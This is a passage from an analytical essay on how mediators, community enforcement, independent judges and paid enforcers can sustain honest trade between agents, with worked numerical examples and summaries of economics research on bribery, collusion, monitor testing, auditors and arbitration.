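A mediator can also make moves on a player's behalf. In *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009), players can delegate their choice to the mediator, which then acts according to who has delegated. It can't force anyone to delegate, and Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) emphasise in an earlier conference version that players remain free to play the game directly.

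In the trade example, suppose the mediator announces two rules. If both agents delegate, it performs for both. If only one delegates, it cheats on that agent's behalf. An agent's own payoffs are then:

| The other agent | Delegate | Perform directly | Cheat directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| delegates | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| performs directly | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| cheats directly | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Delegating always beats performing directly. It is never worse than cheating directly, and it is better if the other agent delegates. Both agents delegating is therefore an equilibrium, and each gets 2. Both cheating directly is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to cheat gets 1 whether it delegates or cheats. But delegating is the better choice if there is any chance that the other agent will delegate.

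This works in a single trade between strangers, whatever their δ. The mediator never has to detect a breach, judge one or collect a fine. A lone delegator also loses nothing by being protected, whereas a cheated buyer would lose by retaliating and so would rather not. Tewolde and colleagues, who use the same payoffs, prove more generally that if some combination of actions makes every player better off than an equilibrium of the original game, a suitable mediator can achieve those payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Their proof concerns what rational players could do, and some of the language models they tested didn't consistently delegate.

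The agents can't replace this mediator by talking, because promises don't change the payoffs, and even if one side's promise is binding, the other gains by cheating. The mediator succeeds because each side's performance depends on the other having given up the chance to cheat.

Giving up that chance has to be final, because cheating becomes the better choice again if the buyer can cancel the payment after the mediator has sent it. The mediator must also be able to act for each agent. It can easily pay from money the buyer has deposited. Performing for the seller is harder, because the mediator needs either a finished analysis whose quality it can check or enough control over the seller's system to make it work carefully. A human analyst could hardly hand over that control, but the operator of a software agent perhaps could.

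The mediator's rules matter more when there are more players. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, each of three agents has 1 to keep or put into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. They get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if none do. If two contribute, they get 1 each and the third gets 2. A mediator that contributes for its delegators whenever at least two have delegated fails, because an agent that stays out gets 2 instead of 1.5. If it contributes only when all three have delegated, an agent that stays out gets 1, so all three delegate. No pair can both do better by leaving together, which is the kind of stability against groups that Monderer and Tennenholtz study. But if a single agent crashes before delegating, everyone gets 1.

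What a mediator can achieve also depends on the information it has. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007) compare mediators with different information and find a natural class that can produce fair and efficient outcomes, stable against deviations by groups, in a very wide range of games. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate mediators with drivers who let a navigation system choose their route.

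### The last step and the power to act

A third party that collects both files and forwards them once both have arrived is a mediator that acts for its delegators. Each agent gives up its last chance to back out, on condition that the other does too. An optimistic protocol arranges this in advance, because a seller that has handed over the locked key can no longer stop the buyer from getting the file. The agents can negotiate, draw random numbers and keep secrets without outside help, but in a one-off trade they need something outside their control to complete the last step.

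A device or program can enforce a commitment in place of a person or firm. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) describes a secure chip inside a user's device as a third party by proxy, because it carries out the third party's instructions and the user can't alter them. Deposits held by a program on a blockchain serve a similar purpose. Whoever designed the chip or program still has to be trustworthy.

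The party that completes the last step can also be separate from the one that judges the work. Pagnia and colleagues suggest using two trusted machines, one to check the items and one to swap them. Only the checking machine needs knowledge of market analysis, and it never has to hold the buyer's money. The swapping machine needs control over both files.

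## Community enforcement compared with a specialised enforcer

In a large market, two agents may trade once and never meet again, so neither can punish the other by ending future trade. Other traders can punish a cheater instead. If a seller cheats one buyer, the next buyer can refuse to pay that seller, even though the next buyer lost nothing in the first deal. This works only if the next buyer knows that something went wrong and has a reason to act on it.

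### Contagion

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, found that a community can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. Pei (2023), in the lecture slides *Lecture 16*, explains the strategy, which does not require agents to know whom they are dealing with. Each agent cooperates until someone cheats in one of its trades. It then cheats everyone it meets, and its partners start cheating too, so the cheating spreads until it reaches the agent that started it.

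Suppose that 100 traders pair up at random each week to play the trade example, and one of them cheats. The next week two traders are infected, the cheat and its victim, and over the following weeks the number grows to about 4, 8, 15, 28, 49, 74 and 93. The cheat earns more than an honest trader for about six weeks, because most of its partners still perform, and less in every week after that. Performing is the better choice if δ is at least about 0.89, compared with 1/2 for two agents that trade only with each other. In a community of 1,000, the cheat stays ahead for only about three weeks longer and the threshold rises only to about 0.93, because the number of infected traders roughly doubles each week at first.

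The threat may fail because the victim may prefer not to carry it out. The victim knows that only one other trader is infected, and by performing it could slow the spread and enjoy normal trade for longer. In the trade example the victim narrowly prefers to cheat, because it gains 1 by cheating and loses up to 0.8 later from the faster spread. If cheating gained it only 0.5, a very patient victim would lose about 0.6 later by passing the infection on, so it would keep performing and the threat against the original cheat would be empty. Kandori's strategy avoids this problem when a trader loses enough by performing against a cheat, but Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

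Under contagion, traders also punish mistakes as harshly as fraud. If each of the 100 traders accidentally fails to perform once in a thousand trades, the first mistake comes after about ten weeks, and within another ten weeks nobody is trading honestly.

The economist Glenn Ellison dealt with the victim's reluctance in 1994 by making the punishment milder. All traders see the same random number each week, and with a fixed probability it triggers an amnesty, after which everyone performs again. The community sets this probability so that a trader in good standing only just prefers to perform. A victim then prefers to cheat, because one more infected trader makes less difference once others are infected. In the 100-trader example with δ = 0.95, the right chance of an amnesty is about 6% a week. Ellison also showed that very patient traders do not need the random number if they run several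 separate sequences of trade, so that a breach in a Monday trade affects only later Monday trades.

Amnesties let cooperation recover from occasional mistakes, though one every 17 weeks would hardly help a community that suffers a mistake every ten weeks. They help even less against agents that always cheat, because a trader that has met several of them may see no point in cooperating after an amnesty. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* finds that the best arrangement within a certain class of equilibria is a version of contagion in which a failed trade only sometimes leads to punishment. Even under this arrangement, traders' welfare falls as errors become more common or cheating becomes more profitable.

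If only sellers can cheat, simple contagion fails. A buyer that gets one bad analysis will still trust the next seller, because that seller is probably honest and the buyer would gain nothing by refusing to trade. Pei describes a later construction that delays the buyers' retaliation until each can assume that many others are already retaliating. It works for large communities of very patient traders, but it depends on what they believe about breaches they did not see.

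### Knowing whom to punish

Traders that know their partners' records can direct punishment at the ones that cheated. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) starts with a community in which each trader learns whether its current partner broke the rules in that partner's last trade. A trader that broke them has to keep its side of the next trade while its new partner cheats it, and then its record is clean.

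Two regular partners can use the same one-week punishment, but here a stranger carries it out. The threshold for δ in the trade example is again 1/2, so good information fully replaces repeated dealing, even if no pair ever meets twice.

Historians and economists often cite the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who relied on agents overseas. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) take the economist Avner Greif's work on these traders as evidence that community enforcement is feasible in practice. Greif contrasted the Maghribis' private arrangements with the public institutions of their Genoese rivals, and argued that the public institutions proved more efficient as the scope for trade expanded in the late Middle Ages.

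Under community enforcement, all traders benefit when someone punishes a cheat, but each would rather leave the work to the others. This is called second-order free riding, because the traders free-ride on enforcement instead of breaking the agreement itself. The problem hardly arises in the trade example, because the punisher gets 3 by cheating the cheat, but in a real boycott the punisher gives up a profitable deal.

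A community can respond by also punishing traders that fail to punish cheats, but Milgrom and colleagues point out that traders may shirk other tasks too. Traders have to check each partner's history, and one that skips the check saves the expense while only its partner notices. Victims have to report cheats, but by then they have already lost their money, and documenting the case mainly protects strangers.

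### A judge without force

Milgrom and colleagues show how a judge who cannot seize anything can solve all these problems together. In their model, traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about each other's past. A trade goes through these steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade honestly only if both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade.
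3. A trader that asked beforehand and was cheated can pay to bring a complaint. The judge always decides correctly and awards damages.
4. The cheat either pays the damages or refuses, and the judge records a refusal permanently.

Traders pay for the query because they can't trade honestly or complain without it. Each trader checks up on its partner to protect itself, which also benefits everyone else. The judge earns a fee from every trade, even if nobody cheats.

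Suppose that in the trade example a query costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5, and half of what a cheat pays in damages is lost before it reaches the victim. A trader in good standing earns 1.9 a week, and one with an unpaid judgment earns 1. At δ = 0.9, good standing is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so a cheat will pay any judgment that costs it less than that. The judgment must cost the cheat at least 1 to cancel the gain from cheating, and the victim must receive at least 0.5 to make complaining worthwhile. All three conditions hold if the victim receives between 0.5 and 4.05. If the victim receives 0.5, the system works for any δ above about 0.53.

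Milgrom and colleagues find that the system also works under much worse conditions. In one of their examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages are lost. Honest trade is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.9, because traders only need to believe that victims would complain and cheats would pay. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so traders pay only for queries.

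### Bribes the judge can refuse and bribes it can't

The judge's record is valuable, so the judge could threaten an honest trader with a false entry unless it pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which this threat fails. Every trader expects that if it pays once, the judge will demand its entire profit in every later trade. A trader that pays therefore has no future profit to protect, so it will cheat its partner the same week and ignore the judgment.

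With the figures above, paying a tiny bribe gives the trader at most 2.9 this week and 1 in every later week. Refusing the bribe and skipping this week's query gives it 1 this week and 1.9 in every later week. Refusing is better if δ is at least about 0.68. When the trader refuses, the judge gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee. Resisting extortion therefore takes more patience than honest trade, which needed a δ of only 0.53.

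A bribe from a guilty trader is harder to prevent. If the judge hides an unpaid judgment, the trader can cheat again and end up 1.9 better off than without a trade. It can offer part of that to the judge, who earns at most 0.2 in query fees from the two traders. The bribe benefits both the judge and the trader but harms the next victim. Milgrom and colleagues say this appears to be the most difficult problem and leave it unsolved.

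Milgrom and colleagues modelled their judge on the medieval "law merchant", a body of commercial law that merchants' own judges applied, and on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. But Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, not private judges or merchants' associations. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed merchants caught cheating, which a judge without force could not have done. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that private judges supported trade among strangers, although the model shows that they could have.

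Milgrom and colleagues offer a reason why states took over enforcement. When a court can seize property, traders don't have to check every partner, so they save the query fee on each trade. This saving grew with the volume of trade.

### An enforcer that needs a motive

An enforcer that can use force still needs a reason to do so. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, punishing lowers the enforcer's own payoff, and nobody can compel the enforcer to do it.

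Each of k producers chooses a level of cooperation x, which reduces its own payoff by x and gives every other member of the group, including the enforcer, a benefit f(x). The enforcer sees what everyone did and can punish a producer, giving up y of its own payoff to reduce the producer's by g(y). Both f and g rise at a decreasing rate. If the game lasted only one round, producers would contribute nothing and the enforcer would punish nobody.

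Under the strategy that turns out to be best when punishment is effective, the enforcer punishes a producer that shirks once, and everyone returns to full cooperation the next period. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop cooperating for good. The highest sustainable levels satisfy two equations:

x = g(y)

y = δ/(1−δ) × k × f(x).

The punishment equals what a producer saves by shirking, and the enforcer's spending on it equals what the enforcer would lose if cooperation collapsed. The enforcer spends on the punishment once but benefits from cooperation in every later period, so even a fairly impatient enforcer will punish severely.

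Suppose eleven agents share a data source. An agent that spends x on upkeep gives each of the others 0.4√x, so spending 1 creates benefits of 4 in total. Let δ be only 0.25. If all eleven contribute and any shirking ends cooperation for good, the most each agent can be induced to spend is x = 1, and the group's net gain is 33 per round.

Now one agent becomes the enforcer and stops contributing. The table compares two ways of punishing a shirker. Either the enforcer acts alone, or the other producers also stop cooperating for one round while the shirker contributes as usual to make amends.

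| Harm to the shirker per unit the enforcer spends | Upkeep if only the enforcer punishes | Upkeep if the community also withdraws | Group's gain under the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 32.2 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 35.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.56 | 2.02 | 38.4 |

In the last row, adding the community's punishment reduces cooperation from 2.56 to 2.02. This happens because the enforcer punishes only to benefit from future cooperation. If the producers withdraw benefits worth 1 to each member, the shirker and the enforcer each lose 1. The enforcer then spends 1 less on punishment, which spares the shirker 1.2, so the shirker's total loss falls by 0.2. When each unit of spending does only 0.5 of harm, the same withdrawal increases the shirker's total loss by 0.5, so the community should join in.

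Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this comparison also determines which of all possible equilibria is best. If each unit the enforcer spends always does at least one unit of harm, the enforcer alone should punish. If the punishment technology is less effective, the community should also withdraw some cooperation. When the enforcer is very ineffective, relying on the community alone is almost as good as the best arrangement.

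An enforcer can increase cooperation and still leave the group worse off. In the first row of the table, upkeep rises from 1 to 1.25, but the group's total gain falls from 33 to 32.2 because one agent no longer contributes. Appointing an enforcer is easier to justify when the group is large, its members are patient, or punishment is effective. The enforcer also takes much of the improvement. In the last row, each producer gets 3.2, compared with 3 before, while the enforcer gets 6.4. That share gives the enforcer something to lose if it neglects its duty.

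Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that it is better to punish a shirker once than several times. A producer facing more punishment would be less willing to contribute in the meantime, and in their analysis this always outweighs the gain from spreading the punishment out. The shirker's immediate return to work also helps to reward the enforcer.

The community still disciplines the enforcer in this arrangement. The threat that makes an enforcer punish can also stop it from robbing the producers, as long as they can see robbery as easily as a failure to punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention a more realistic version with several ranks, in which each enforcer answers to the one above and only the top rank answers to the community.

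### When nobody sees everything

In a large group, members may see only their own dealings. This weakens the threat against the enforcer, because a producer learns that the enforcer has failed only by seeing an offence go unpunished. News of an enforcer's failure therefore spreads more slowly than news of cheating does under contagion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky nevertheless find that one-time punishment by enforcers supports more cooperation than contagion if punishment is effective enough or members are patient enough.

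If each member can also see what happened in its partner's most recent dealings, enforcers can generally sustain as much cooperation as when everybody sees everything, but they may no longer be the best possible arrangement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky construct an example with two enforcers and four producers in which a producer that shirks three times in a row can face both an enforcer's punishment and the end of cooperation. The enforcer agrees to punish because it doesn't know about the earlier offences and expects cooperation to resume. This raises cooperation only from 493.827 to 493.830, so the exception matters more for the theorem than in practice. It also depends on the enforcer's ignorance. When enforcers see everything and producers don't, a single punishment by the enforcer is again the best method, provided that producers don't treat people differently because of who they are.

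The case for an enforcer is much stronger when people make mistakes. Under contagion, a single mistake starts a collapse. Under one-time punishment, a collapse starts only if a producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then makes one in response. If each errs once in a thousand times, both err together once in a million. A community of 100 traders that would expect its first collapse after about ten weeks under contagion would expect it after around 10,000 weeks with an enforcer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky relate the fragility of contagion to accounts of societies with weak states, such as a study of Somalia, in which small offences set off major feuds.

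### When a conviction brings in the community

Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, people exchange some tasks with neighbours, who shun anyone who lets them down, and other tasks on a wider market, where an authority catches and fines some of the cheats. The cheat's neighbours may hear of a conviction and shun the cheat too, which adds to the punishment at no expense to the authority. Jackson and Xing add that a private company running an online platform could take the authority's place.

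In one numerical example, a task costs 1 if a person does it alone, 0.8 if a neighbour does it, and 0.4 if someone on the market does it. The fine for cheating on the market is 0.5, and the neighbours learn of half of all convictions. If people do everything on the market, a cheat saves 0.4 and risks only the fine, so the authority must catch 80% of cheats to deter cheating. If people keep a fifth of their tasks in the community, a cheat whom the neighbours shun also loses 0.8 in future help. The average penalty for a conviction is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so catching 44% is enough.

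Keeping tasks in the community has a price, since neighbours do them less efficiently. Whether it is worth paying depends on what enforcement costs, measured here as the cost of catching every cheat:

| Cost of catching every cheat | Best share of tasks in the community |
|---|---|
| Below 0.225 | None |
| 0.225 to 0.405 | 20% |
| 0.405 to 0.78 | Rises from 20% to 37.5% |
| Above 0.78 | All |

The share jumps from zero to 20% because a smaller community couldn't enforce its own exchanges. Someone who does little business with the neighbours loses too little when they shun him.

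Jackson and Xing also report that countries with both strong communities and the rule of law have especially high economic output, though they caution that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. The combination depends on trust in the authority. If corrupt officials convict innocent people, neighbours learn less about a person from a conviction, and honest members value the community less because they too may be shunned. Once neighbours stop believing convictions, they stop acting on them, and the authority abruptly loses their help.

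The two models have more in common than their conclusions suggest. In both, the specialised enforcer deters cheats alone when enforcement requires few resources or is effective, and the community takes part otherwise. The main disagreement comes from the enforcer's motives. Jackson and Xing's authority catches as many cheats as its budget allows, so shunning a cheat can't reduce the authority's effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer works only for the sake of future cooperation, so anything that reduces that cooperation also reduces the enforcer's effort.

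How precisely the community can target its punishment also matters. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main model, producers choose how much to contribute before they know whom they will meet, so they can't withhold benefits from a cheat without also depriving the enforcer. They note that harsher punishments may be possible without this restriction. In another version, members can shut out one person, but shunning just replaces the round of withdrawn cooperation, so more precise punishment alone doesn't reverse their result. The community can most safely add its own punishment when the enforcer's income doesn't depend on how much the members cooperate afterwards.

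According to Jackson and Xing, Avinash Dixit found in 2003 that medium-sized communities do worse than small ones or larger ones with a government. A plausible reason is that a medium-sized group has too many members to keep track of and too little trade to pay for an enforcer. Jackson and Xing avoid the question of size by assuming that communities are small enough for everyone to notice misconduct at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that larger groups gain more from an enforcer even if everyone sees everything, because the enforcer has more cooperation to lose.

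### What new names do to records

Contagion doesn't depend on names, so a cheat can't escape it by changing its name. Records are much more vulnerable to name changes. In the law merchant example, a trader will not pay a judgment that costs more than a new name. The judgment has to cost at least 1 to deter cheating, so the system fails once a new name costs less than 1, however valuable a good reputation is. An authority can avoid this problem by fining the operator behind the agent, but it has to find the operator first.

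The community can remove the advantage of a new name by treating every newcomer as if it had just cheated. Under the rule that Milgrom and colleagues describe for well-informed traders, the newcomer performs in its first trade while its partner cheats it, and then it is in good standing. A trader that cheats and changes its name gets 3 and then 0, the same as it would have got under its old name. But each honest newcomer also loses 2 in its first trade while its partner gains only 1, so if operators replace their agents every ten weeks, the community loses about 0.1 per agent per week.

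A lasting identity avoids this loss. Jackson and Xing point out that people have more reason to behave well on a platform if their own small community can recognise them there than if they are anonymous. For software, the equivalent would be a record attached to the operator that carries over when the operator replaces an agent.

Such a record also has to follow the trader between marketplaces. Milgrom and colleagues note that a merchant could cheat at one of the smaller fairs and keep his right to trade at Champagne. They count this as an advantage Champagne had over competing fairs, and admit that their model doesn't explain how news of a trader's dishonesty would travel between places.

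## What independence an enforcer needs

Two agents that can't count on future trade or a watchful community can hire an outsider to fine whichever one cheats. But an enforcer that can fine traders can also take bribes to change its verdict, and Milgrom and colleagues found no remedy for this in their model of the law merchant. The trade example suggests roughly how much the parties must pay an enforcer before it will refuse bribes.

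### The fine, the bribe and the fee

Suppose the enforcer judges each agent separately after every trade, with the same detection rate (p = 0.6) and false alarm rate (q = 0.1) as the automated check that regular partners used earlier. It fines any agent it finds in breach an amount F, and the money leaves the pair without going to the enforcer. If the other agent performs, an agent expects 2 − qF from performing and 3 − pF from cheating. If the other agent cheats, both figures are 2 lower. Either way, performing is at least as good when

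(p − q)F ≥ 1.

With these error rates, the fine must be at least 2, and honest agents lose 0.2 per trade on average to false fines. All the figures in this example are hypothetical.

A guilty agent will pay up to 2 to escape the fine, and so will an honest agent threatened with a false verdict. If the enforcer sold every acquittal for 1, a cheating agent would expect to pay 0.6 and an honest one 0.1. The difference of 0.5 is less than the gain from cheating, so both agents would cheat.

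Now suppose that when the enforcer sells a verdict, traders find out with probability r = 0.5 and never use it again. It handles one trade a week for a fee φ, and its own δ is 0.9, so its later fees are worth 9φ today. It will refuse a bribe of F if

r × δ/(1−δ) × φ ≥ F.

Here that means 4.5φ ≥ 2, so the fee must be at least 0.44 per trade. If the agents split it, each nets 2 − 0.2 − 0.22 = 1.58. That is well above the 1 each gets when both cheat, though patient partners could each get 1.8 from an equally accurate public signal without hiring anyone. The 0.44 has to be profit, so the fee must also cover any cost of judging.

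An enforcer with perfect information needs a fine of only 1. No agent will pay a bribe of more than 1 to avoid that fine, so a fee of 0.22 is enough to keep the enforcer from accepting one, and each agent nets 1.89. Accuracy both removes false fines and reduces the bribe an agent would pay.

| | Fine | Fee per trade | Each agent nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, q = 0.1 | 2 | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| Same, but the enforcer can extort both agents at once | 2 | 0.89 | 1.36 |
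| Same as the first row, but each fine goes to the other agent | 2 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Perfect information | 1 | 0.22 | 1.89 |

An enforcer with more customers has more fees to lose, so a lower fee per trade can keep it honest, but how much lower depends on how many verdicts it can sell before traders may find out. If it handles ten trades a week and can sell only one verdict in that time, a fee of 0.044 is enough. If it can sell verdicts in all ten trades that week, the bribes grow as fast as the fees, and with the same one in two chance that the whole scheme comes to light, the fee is 0.44 again. If each sale carries its own one in two risk, ten sales are almost certain to come out and the fee falls to 0.22, but more customers can't lower it further. A program that judges thousands of trades at once could demand money in all of them before any news got out.

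Giving each fine to the other agent would save the honest agents money, since each would receive as much in false fines as it paid. But each would then gain 2 from a verdict against the other, so the enforcer could sell convictions as well as acquittals. Each agent would also have a reason to complain about good work, as in Lang's example of a fined buyer. However, the victim of a bought acquittal would lose 2 and so would try harder to expose it. If that raised r to 0.8, the fee could fall to 0.28. Letting the enforcer keep the fines would be worse than either arrangement, because the enforcer would profit from breach, like Eswaran and Kotwal's outsider.

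### Side deals between the supervisor and the supervised

A flat wage removes the supervisor's own reason to lie, but someone else can still supply one. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986) studies an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, while the owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

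If the owner could see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, it could pay the supervisor a fixed wage, as in Fuchs's paper, and make the worker's pay depend on the supervisor's report. The owner would then know as much as if it had inspected the sample itself.

Now suppose the supervisor and the worker can make a side deal that the owner can't see. They can share whatever a good report earns, so the supervisor reports few faults whatever the sample contains. The owner, who could learn everything by paying a wage when side deals were impossible, now learns nothing however much it pays, so it wouldn't hire a supervisor. Tirole notes that this result is extreme because the owner in the example has no other information. An owner that later saw something related to the true quality could make the supervisor's pay depend on it. The chance of exposure r serves the same purpose in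 the trade example. If r were 0, no flat fee would be high enough to keep the enforcer from taking a bribe.

Most of the side payments are not money, which makes them harder to ban. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told management little. Tirole also argues that long relationships help such coalitions last, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts.

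An enforcer can spend little time with any one party and still expect the long career that the fee condition relies on. A marketplace could keep the same enforcers for years and assign them to different traders each week.

A party can also pay the supervisor not to inspect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model. In the trade example, an agent that plans to cheat would pay at most 1.2, its expected fine. A fee that stops the enforcer from selling a verdict for 2 will usually stop this deal too, if traders are as likely to discover it as a sold verdict and the enforcer saves little by skipping the inspection.

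### Why an honest certifier can't be cheap

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out what a certifier, such as an auditor or a testing laboratory, must charge for certification if it is to refuse bribes to protect its reputation. Each period a new producer brings one good to market. Only the producer knows the good's quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers pay what they expect the quality to be, so without certification every good sells for 1/2.

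For a price P, the certifier inspects the good and announces its quality. Producers with quality above 2P pay for this, and the others sell their goods uncertified for P. A producer with a worthless good would therefore gain 1 − P from a false top grade, and that is the bribe most likely to tempt the certifier. Buyers discover the true quality after using the good, and they never trust a certifier that has lied. If inspection costs c and the producer can pay the bribe in cash, the certifier stays honest when

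1 − P ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (1 − 2P)(P − c).

The right-hand side is the value of the certifier's future profits. If inspection is free and the price is 0.1, δ must be at least about 0.92. At a price of 0.25, which maximises the certifier's profit, δ need only be 0.857.

A price above 0.25 works slightly better. When certification costs more, better goods stay uncertified, so uncertified goods sell for more. A bad producer then gains less from a false grade and will offer a smaller bribe. A small increase above the profit-maximising price hardly reduces profit, so the smaller bribe outweighs the loss. The best price here is about 0.29, which lowers the threshold only to 0.854. A price close to cost is a larger danger because it leaves the certifier with almost no profit to lose.

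Strausz also finds that a single certifier can stay honest at a lower price than several that share the market, so price competition tends to leave only one. In his model producers come to market one at a time, so the certifier can sell only one false grade before buyers find out. A single certifier that could cheat all its customers at once would lose much of this advantage. A monopoly also makes the threat to abandon a dishonest enforcer less believable, because traders may keep using it if there is no other.

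A certifier's other business with the firms it certifies can act as a bribe. Enron allegedly rewarded its auditor, Andersen, with lucrative additional contracts, and after Enron's collapse American law separated auditing from consulting. Strausz objects that this separation also reduces the profits an auditor would lose if it were caught, which could make capture more likely. Whether the separation helps depends on whether such contracts serve more as bribes or as a reason for the auditor to protect its reputation. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner suggest that certifiers could instead guard against bribery by publishing less precise information. This can reduce their profits, but it also limits the bribes a producer can offer.

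### Testing the enforcer with planted breaches

A well-paid enforcer may take no bribes and still not do its job. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for finding a mismatch, he'll report one without checking, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to check.

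In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

The rarer the tests are, the larger the reward for spotting one must be. In Rahman's main example, the monitor pays 1 to find out whether a worker has worked. The owner secretly tells the worker to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. The monitor gets 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1−μ) for correctly reporting shirking. Guessing either answer without checking earns 1 on average, while checking earns 2 and costs 1, so the monitor is just willing to check. If the owner plants shirking in one case out of twenty, the reward for spotting it has to be 20.

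The enforcer in the trade example makes mistakes even when it looks carefully. Suppose looking costs it 0.1 per case and one case in ten is a test. The work is known to be good in half the tests and bad in the other half. An enforcer that looks carefully gets 75% of the tests right, and one that guesses gets 50%. To make looking worthwhile, the bonus for each right answer must be at least 0.1/(0.1 × 0.25) = 4, which averages 0.3 per case for a careful enforcer.

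According to Rahman, tests like this are common. American airport inspectors see images of bombs superimposed on their screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, mixes in pictures whose quality is already known. These tests measure diligence, though, and a corrupt enforcer could pass all of them. An enforcer offered a bribe knows that the case isn't an ordinary test, so some tests must include a bribe offer. Police departments have similarly set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would ask for protection money.

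Tests like these are also better evidence than a single wrong verdict. An honest enforcer with p = 0.6 misses 40% of breaches, so one false acquittal is weak evidence of bribery. Extortion is harder to detect because an honest agent that pays receives a correct verdict. Checking past verdicts would not reveal it, so agents need a safe way to report demands for money.

Rahman acknowledges that collusion is the weak point. If the worker tells the monitor what the owner asked for, the monitor can collect its reward without checking the work. Whoever sets the tests must also be separate from the worker and the monitor. An owner who did the monitoring would rather not confirm that the worker deserves to be paid, and a worker who set the tests would ignore its own instructions to avoid paying the monitor.

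Adding layers of supervision doesn't necessarily help. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of guardians who each watch the next and have no ethical motives. If any two neighbours can strike a deal to avoid a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. The chain has to include someone or something the neighbours can't corrupt, such as a victim they can't identify in advance or a public record they can't change.

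### The auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that may pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Safeguards limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, required an audit firm to leave a plant after three years, and let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the audits were unreliable. The usual price of an audit was often lower than the cost of measuring the pollution, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

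Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They divided 473 plants at random, with 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
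2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

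Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, and auditors reported 50 to 70% more pollution.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings, which also faced the harshest penalties.

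The experiment can't show which part had the largest effect, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat readings. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take a side payment on top of the higher fee. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the quality of a market analysis.

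### When one side knows the arbitrators

Many contracts let the parties choose the arbitrator, which seems fair if both can object. In disputes between American investors and their brokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side can strike some names. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would remove those who favoured the other, leaving the more neutral ones.

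Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined roughly 5,000 such cases from 1998 to 2019. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen from the random lists than those who tended to favour consumers. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

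Brokerage firms go to arbitration repeatedly and reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, while most customers go only once. The firms' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a lawyer who specialised in it.

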